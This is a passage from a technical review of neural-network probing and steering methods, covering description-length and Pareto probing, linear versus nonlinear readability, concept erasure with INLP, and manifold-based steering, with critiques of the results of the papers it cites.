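Sending the labels without any probe would take 800 bits. The linear probe takes slightly more because it fits noise. The quadratic probe and the MLP end up almost equally good, but the MLP needs more examples. Voita and Titov estimate the bits needed to describe the probe itself by subtracting the bits the labels would take with a fully trained probe from the total. If the labels would take 64 bits with either trained probe, describing the quadratic rule takes 111 bits and describing the MLP's takes 256.

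The other method, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and adds the KL divergence between these distributions and a prior to the number of bits needed to encode the labels. A weight that can be imprecise takes fewer bits, and training removes hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save on the labels.

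Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data and their MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The online codelengths for about 950,000 words, in thousands of bits, were:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
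| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. On layer 1, accuracy differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits. Variational coding gave similar results, with layer 1 codelengths of 85 for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. It also shrank the probe to 664 input coordinates and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 824 coordinates and layers of 272 and 260 units for the random ones.

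Codelengths were also more stable than accuracies. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 was more accurate depended on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code. A second experiment used a different dataset with about 2.1 million training words. Encoding the real part-of-speech tags took 192,000 bits using ELMo's first layer, 294,000 using a version with random layers and 462,000 using word vectors alone. The trained and random versions differed by only 2.1 points in accuracy.

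Unlike a word-level control task, description length counts the bits needed to learn a rule, but a simple rule adds few bits. An MLP that learns to compare the grammatical number of a subject and a verb may need only a few hundred extra. With 800 labels, the 256 bits in the example are about a third of a bit per label, but with a million labels, even several thousand bits would hardly affect the total. Researchers should therefore report the probe's share of the codelength separately and compare codes for the same number of labels.

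### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that variational codelengths depend on the prior, which a researcher could choose to favour almost any probe. They also give up the rule, from the mutual-information paper Pimentel led, of always choosing the most accurate probe. They argue that following this rule amounts to building the best possible tagger.

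Choosing only for simplicity is no better. It favours one-hot vectors, which have one coordinate per word, because the word alone usually determines the tag. Looking up each word's tag in the training data gives the correct tag 86% of the time in English.

They instead plot every probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. To compare representations, they measure the Pareto hypervolume, essentially the area under the frontier. They recommend showing the frontier curves as well.

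The complexity of a linear probe can be measured by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Neither can be used to compare linear probes with MLP probes. A measure that works for both is how accurately the probe fits the training set when its labels are shuffled across individual words.

With linear probes on parts of speech, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. When they probed for complete dependency trees in English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

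For the solstice concept, suppose the probes receive only the plane of the circle and 2,000 examples. The linear and quadratic probes have three and six weights, so they fit little more than half of the shuffled labels, while the wide MLP fits more. On the real labels, the linear probe stays near 50% and the other two approach 100%. The frontier therefore runs from the linear probe to the quadratic one, and the MLP falls below it because it adds complexity without improving accuracy. If the researcher hadn't tried a quadratic probe, the MLP would be on the frontier.

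The plot would be useless if the probes received all 4,096 coordinates, because even the linear probe could then memorise 2,000 shuffled labels and all three would have maximum complexity. She would need more examples or a projection onto fewer directions. Measuring complexity by polynomial degree, as in Lee and Kondor's hierarchy, avoids this problem but doesn't apply to MLPs.

### What counts as represented

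Many interpretability researchers count a concept as represented only if a linear probe can read it, because they think later layers read activations through linear maps. Attention copies information between tokens through a linear map, and another linear map turns the last activation into token scores. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that any feature that passes through such a map must lie in a linear subspace that is the same in every context.

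The theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover, so it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which compute W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, a function that starts with a linear map need not be linear. Two hidden units are enough to compute "within 45° of a solstice" from the circle (see "MLP probes"), and a feed-forward layer has far more than two. The network can therefore compute the concept in a single layer, even though a linear probe extracts 0 bits about it. Attention isn't purely linear either, since its weights depend on products of two activations.

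An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports the same point. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output map with an MLP. The network reached about 95% validation accuracy, but a linear probe on the MLP's input activations was right only about 20% of the time. In some other runs, the representations of the numbers did form circles, and the linear probe succeeded. Saurez and colleagues take this as evidence that linear outputs force representations to be linear. It is at least as good evidence that a network can use information a linear probe misses when a nonlinear component reads the activations, as happens in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer.

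The linear criterion is most convincing at the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the main theoretical results apply only there, and warn against extending them to earlier layers. They also want the hypothesis to be falsifiable. If researchers count only linearly readable concepts as represented, no experiment could show that a representation is nonlinear. The survey's counterexamples include recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.

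A linear probe can miss a concept even when the concept has its own direction. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that when concepts outnumber coordinates, recovering them requires nonlinear inference. For example, three concepts could be represented by unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ in a plane, 120° apart, with only one concept active at a time, at a positive strength. A linear probe for the strength of the first concept would have to give 1 on v₁ and 0 on v₂ and v₃, but its three outputs must add up to zero because the vectors do. The nonlinear score ReLU(v₁ · x) equals the strength exactly.

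The opposite position, that any readable information counts, makes it hard to tell whether the network or the probe did the calculation. In the earlier example of adding 34 and 58, a large MLP probe can output the sum as soon as one activation contains both numbers. A linear probe will generally succeed only after the network has done most of the addition. Its success is therefore better evidence that the network has calculated the sum, while the MLP's success mainly shows that the sum could be calculated from the activation. For some purposes, researchers do want to know what could be calculated. For example, a researcher testing whether an attacker could recover a person's gender from stored activations should use the strongest probe available.

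Grading readability by how powerful a decoder is needed avoids choosing a single threshold. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applied increasingly powerful decoders to 72 model-task pairs. In 61, the model's own output matrix decoded the answer from a middle layer. One more needed a version of that matrix that rescales and shifts each coordinate, five needed an MLP probe, and in the last five no decoder worked. The paper interprets the five MLP-only cases as nonlinear encoding, but it didn't test an ordinary linear probe, which can learn directions that the output matrix doesn't use. Some of those five may therefore be linearly readable.

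Reports of a graded result should include the probe family and the number of labels, along with the model, layer, concept and dataset that Lee and colleagues ask for. For middle layers, a small MLP with one hidden layer is a reasonable choice for the most complex probe, because the next feed-forward layer could perform the same kind of calculation. Deeper probes can perform calculations that would take the network several layers.

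## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a very simple probe shows only that a concept can be read from the activations, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activation and measure how the output responds. With a linear probe, the obvious change is to delete the probe's direction or push the activation along it. A nonlinear probe has no single direction, so she has to choose among several interventions, each of which can give misleading results for different reasons.

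### Readable but unused

A network can carry information that it doesn't need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by varying whether the training task required a property, such as a sentence's tense or the grammatical number of its subject. Probes read the property about equally well whether or not the task required it. The result held even with word embeddings trained from scratch, so pretrained embeddings can't explain it.

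Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network's predictions depend on a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, projected the activations so that the probe's score became constant, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until the newest probe's accuracy was within one point of that from always choosing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

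Projection can damage an activation whatever it removes, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results as percentages:

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
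| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe reads a property and how important that property is for word prediction, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well. Probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for removing random directions.

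They also conclude that BERT needs dependency information, but the evidence for this is weak. The procedure removed all but 30 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT predicted masked words, its accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. Removing phrase-boundary information from middle layers lowered BERT's accuracy on masked words somewhat, so the network may use this information earlier and then retain it without using it further.

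INLP also removes only what linear probes can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers must have recovered the tags from nonlinear traces or from the surrounding words.

INLP may remove nothing when only a nonlinear probe can read the concept. On a flat circle of months, for example, a linear probe trained in the usual way for "near a solstice" does no better than always answering no, so the procedure stops immediately. The researcher could instead delete the whole plane of the circle, but this would remove the month itself, so a drop in performance would not show that the network needed the solstice concept in particular.

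### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many studies delete only the probe's own direction:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Jiang shows why this says little about whether the network needs the concept. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The network's output collapses if it uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. In both cases y is still available, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

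Retraining the probe after the deletion reveals this problem. Jiang did this with small networks with 128 coordinates, using 15 combinations of task and architecture with four seeds each. After one deletion, the retrained probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases.

Deleting many directions had a much larger effect than deleting one. Two of the tasks were parity, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and combining successive reorderings of three items. On these tasks, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions that INLP found reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Most of the networks' performance on these tasks therefore depended on representations that had looked unused.

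By Jiang's standard, however, many of these deletions were incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one seed reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. On parity, the LSTM (a type of recurrent network) lost 97% of its accuracy above chance, but a retrained probe was still right 86% of the time. This shows that the deletion destroyed the form of the information the network used, but not that it removed the information.

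The opposite also happened once, in a network that used the Mamba architecture. After 23 deletions, a new linear probe for parity performed at chance, but the network still solved the task. Parity had been most readable at the final layer, so little of the network remained to recompute it. This could happen if the output stage could still use a nonlinear trace of parity, but one seed is weak evidence.

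### Personas after a linear erasure

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, measured directly how much a nonlinear probe can recover after INLP. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji or refuses to answer. INLP found 18 to 23 directions per persona at layer 20. After the researchers deleted them, probes for six personas had these accuracies, where 0.5 is chance:

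| Probe | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MLP | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| RBF | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Retraining only a linear probe would have suggested that the persona was gone. Retraining one kind of nonlinear probe isn't enough either, since Ravfogel and colleagues found that erasing a concept under one kernel doesn't prevent probes with other kernels from recovering it. A researcher who claims to have removed a concept should therefore retrain several kinds of probe.

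Malik and ElSherief also used the directions to steer the model. They split each activation into the part inside the persona's subspace and the rest, and rescaled the first part:

h_new = h_rest + β h_persona

A β of 2 strengthens the persona, 0 removes the part that INLP found, and a negative value reverses it. A second search for the subspace, using MLP probes instead of linear ones, found directions that controlled the personas about as well, except that they amplified the Chinese-speaking persona about 50% more.

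This comparison covers one layer of one model. Both versions rescale a flat subspace, so the comparison tests whether an MLP finds better directions, but not whether the persona lies on a curve. The information that nonlinear probes recovered after the deletion lies outside the linear subspace, so rescaling that subspace does not test whether the model uses that information.

### Following a probe's gradient

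A researcher can also change the concept's value instead of removing it. With an MLP probe, she can move the activation along the gradient of the probe's score, much as Li and colleagues used their probe to edit a model's representation of an Othello board. The gradient's direction changes from point to point, and the path can leave the manifold.

A quadratic probe for "near a solstice" on the unit circle shows both effects. Its score and gradient are

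s = x₁² − 3/4 and ∇s = (2x₁, 0)

with June at (1, 0) and December at (−1, 0). The gradient is (1, 0) at 60° and (−1, 0) at 120°, so the two points move towards different solstices. At 90° it is zero, and the probe gives no direction at all.

Moving the point at 60°, (0.5, 0.87), by 0.5 along the gradient gives (1, 0.87), which has the same score as June. But this new point is 1.32 from the centre, and the network never places a month at that distance. The probe was fitted only on the circle, so its high score there is no evidence that the network would treat the point as June.

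Keeping only the gradient's component along the circle fixes this. That component is −sin 2θ, with positive values pointing towards larger angles. At 60° it is negative, so the activation moves back towards June at 0°, where the component is zero and the movement stops. This correction requires an estimate of the manifold, which the probe doesn't provide.

To test any such edit, researchers need to measure how it changes the network's output and compare that with the effect of random changes of the same size. For an MLP probe, they also need to repeat the test with probes trained from several random seeds.

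### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

If she has fitted a manifold, she can move along it and doesn't need the probe's gradient. Compare this with ordinary linear steering, which takes the straight path between two activations h₀ and h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. On the unit circle, if the endpoints are an angle Δ apart, the distance from the centre along this path is

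√(1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 − cos Δ))

On a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced weekdays, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the straight path between them is only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 from that midpoint, and Saturday, on the far side, is 1.22 away. Halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday are 0.45 away and Saturday is 2 away. The straight path therefore loses most of the information about the day. Between neighbouring days the choice of path hardly matters, because the straight path stays at least 0.90 from the centre.

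A real weekday ring isn't completely empty inside. But for days two apart, even the uncertain prompts of Gupta and colleagues moved Llama's activations only to 0.43 of the ring's radius on average. A long straight step can go much closer to the center.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts asked questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curved path is

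h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the endpoints' positions along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. They replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path and recorded the probability of each answer.

On the curved path, the probability moved from one day to the next in order, while on the straight path it jumped between distant days. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, adds that the straight path produced tokens that weren't days of the week.

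To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. For each steered output p, they found the closest point q on that curve using the distance −log Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical, and added up the distances along the path. They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through the ordinary outputs, searching for activations that would produce it, and measuring how closely those activations followed the curve at layer 28. An R² of 1 would mean an exact match.

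| Concept | Distance from ordinary outputs, curved path | Distance from ordinary outputs, straight path | R² of the activations found | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path stayed 2.6 to 3 times closer to the ordinary outputs. This is good evidence that steering works better when it passes through activations like those the model normally produces.

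The experiment is weaker evidence for a smooth curve. The curved path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to answer with those days along the way. Moving in a straight line from each day's average to the next would give the same result. Comparing the two paths would show whether the curve between the days matters, which Gupta and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Layer 28 is also close to the output of a 32-layer model, and the averages are grouped by answer, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model represents its answer than of how it calculates it.

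Moving a representation along the circle of months can also test whether the model uses a concept that no linear probe reads, such as "near a solstice". If an output depends on the month only through this concept, a quarter-turn from June to September should change the output, but a half-turn from June to December should not, because both months are near a solstice.

### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* bends the path without fitting an explicit curve. It uses kernel PCA, which finds principal components among the products of coordinates that a polynomial kernel computes. The method has four steps:

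1. Convert the activation to its kernel PCA coordinates, using a polynomial of degree 2 or 3.
2. Move these coordinates a distance α in the direction from the unwanted class's average to the wanted class's average.
3. Find an activation that approximately has the new coordinates.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the kernel PCA coordinates did not capture.

With degree 1, this reduces to ordinary steering with principal components.

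On the most curved of the synthetic spheres described earlier, with a radius below 1, Curveball's results stayed about three times closer to the data than those of linear steering. Part of this advantage may come from step size. The tests used steps of up to 20, and a straight step of that length from a sphere of radius 1 has to end far from it. Step 3 of Curveball uses the training data to help reconstruct the activation, which tends to keep it nearby. A distance α in kernel coordinates also differs in size from a distance α in activation space.

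The researchers also report better control than linear steering for several behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, which is more relevant to real models. They attribute this to curvature, which they measure as the geodesic distance between two activations divided by their straight-line distance. From Monday to Thursday on the unit circle, for example, this ratio is 2.69/1.95, or 1.38. However, they measure the geodesic in activation space and the straight line in the coordinates of a smaller model trained to compress the activations. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show curvature by itself, because a flat space would have a ratio of 3 if decompressing tripled every length.

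### Does a large probe gap predict that steering fails?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* claims that a large probe gap marks a layer where the concept is nonlinearly encoded and linear steering is unlikely to work. If so, a researcher could use the gap to choose between straight and curved steering before intervening.

Its gap differs from the probe gap used so far. The linear side uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer's activation h and checks whether the top token is the right answer. This requires no training. The nonlinear side trains an MLP f with 512 hidden units to correct the activation, then applies the same output matrix to h + f(h).

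A large gap can therefore include linearly encoded information. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was right 26.0% of the time at layer 22. A tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction, was right 69.8% of the time, so a linear map could evidently recover much of the information that had looked nonlinear.

The paper also reports that ordinary linear probes had a cross-validated accuracy above 93% at every layer. If these probes used the same groups as the steering, their accuracy is poor evidence for or against the concepts being linearly readable where the gap was large, because those groups were very unequal. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", only 10 of 433 prompts had the target answer, so a probe that always answered no would be right 97.7% of the time.

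The claim about steering fits the data within a single concept. For arithmetic, the gap between the MLP's accuracy and the logit lens's fell from 0.880 at layer 18 to 0.200 at layer 23, where steering worked best. But the MLP's accuracy stayed between 0.85 and 0.90 over these layers, so the gap shrank almost entirely because the logit lens became more accurate. The paper reports correlations across layers of 0.72 to 0.87 between the logit lens's accuracy and the effect of steering, but none for the gap.

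The geography results suggest that the gap adds little. The logit lens had almost the same accuracy at layers 22 and 25 (26.0% and 28.0%), so the gaps were probably similar too. But steering had its largest effect at layer 22 and only 0.1% of that effect at layer 25.

Comparing concepts doesn't support the claim either. Across the paper's five main concepts, the rank correlation between gap and steering effect is −0.4. The paper reports two different effects for geography, 0.084 and 0.240, and using the larger one changes the correlation to 0.1. Five concepts are too few for either correlation to tell us much.

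The logit lens itself is better supported as a predictor of steering success. Across 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe or Asia, its best accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. But many of these concepts scored near zero on both measures, and the correlation was 0.52 among the 12 with an accuracy above 0.1 in Gemma-2-2B. Low accuracy is a useful warning that linear steering towards an answer will fail at that layer, but it doesn't show that the concept is curved.

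### When the map does the work

An intervention can also succeed without showing that the network uses the mechanism the researcher has in mind. In causal abstraction, she proposes an algorithm, such as "find the subject's number, find the verb's number, then compare them". She chooses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, changes one variable, and converts the result back into an activation. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, she concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

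In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any function. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can then be matched to any algorithm by choosing a suitable map.

An unrestricted map can act roughly like a lookup table. When the researcher changes the subject from singular to plural, the map has to return some activation, and it can return one already known to make the network output the answer the algorithm predicts. The network need not represent the subject's number separately, because the table has done the comparison. The same problem arises when an expressive probe learns the task, except that the probe reads activations and the map is used to change them.

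Most researchers avoid the problem by using linear maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, not from the definition of causal abstraction. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they conclude that the test needs some assumption about how networks encode information. Linear maps can still mislead, however. Jiang cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a subspace changed the output as expected, but through a normally dormant pathway.

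A linear map may be too restrictive for curved representations, so researchers need other safeguards against an overly flexible map. They can fit the map to unmodified activations before looking at any steered outputs, use few adjustable parameters, and test it on held-out inputs and values. They can also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the map makes that network appear to implement the algorithm too, success on the trained network is not evidence for the mechanism.

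Wurgaft and colleagues' curved path meets the first two conditions, because they fitted a curve with a single coordinate to ordinary activations. Their reverse test has much more freedom, because the search could adjust each activation along 32 directions until the output matched the target. The match is therefore not evidence. The only support for their conclusion is that the activations the search found resemble the curve, even though it did not optimize for that resemblance.
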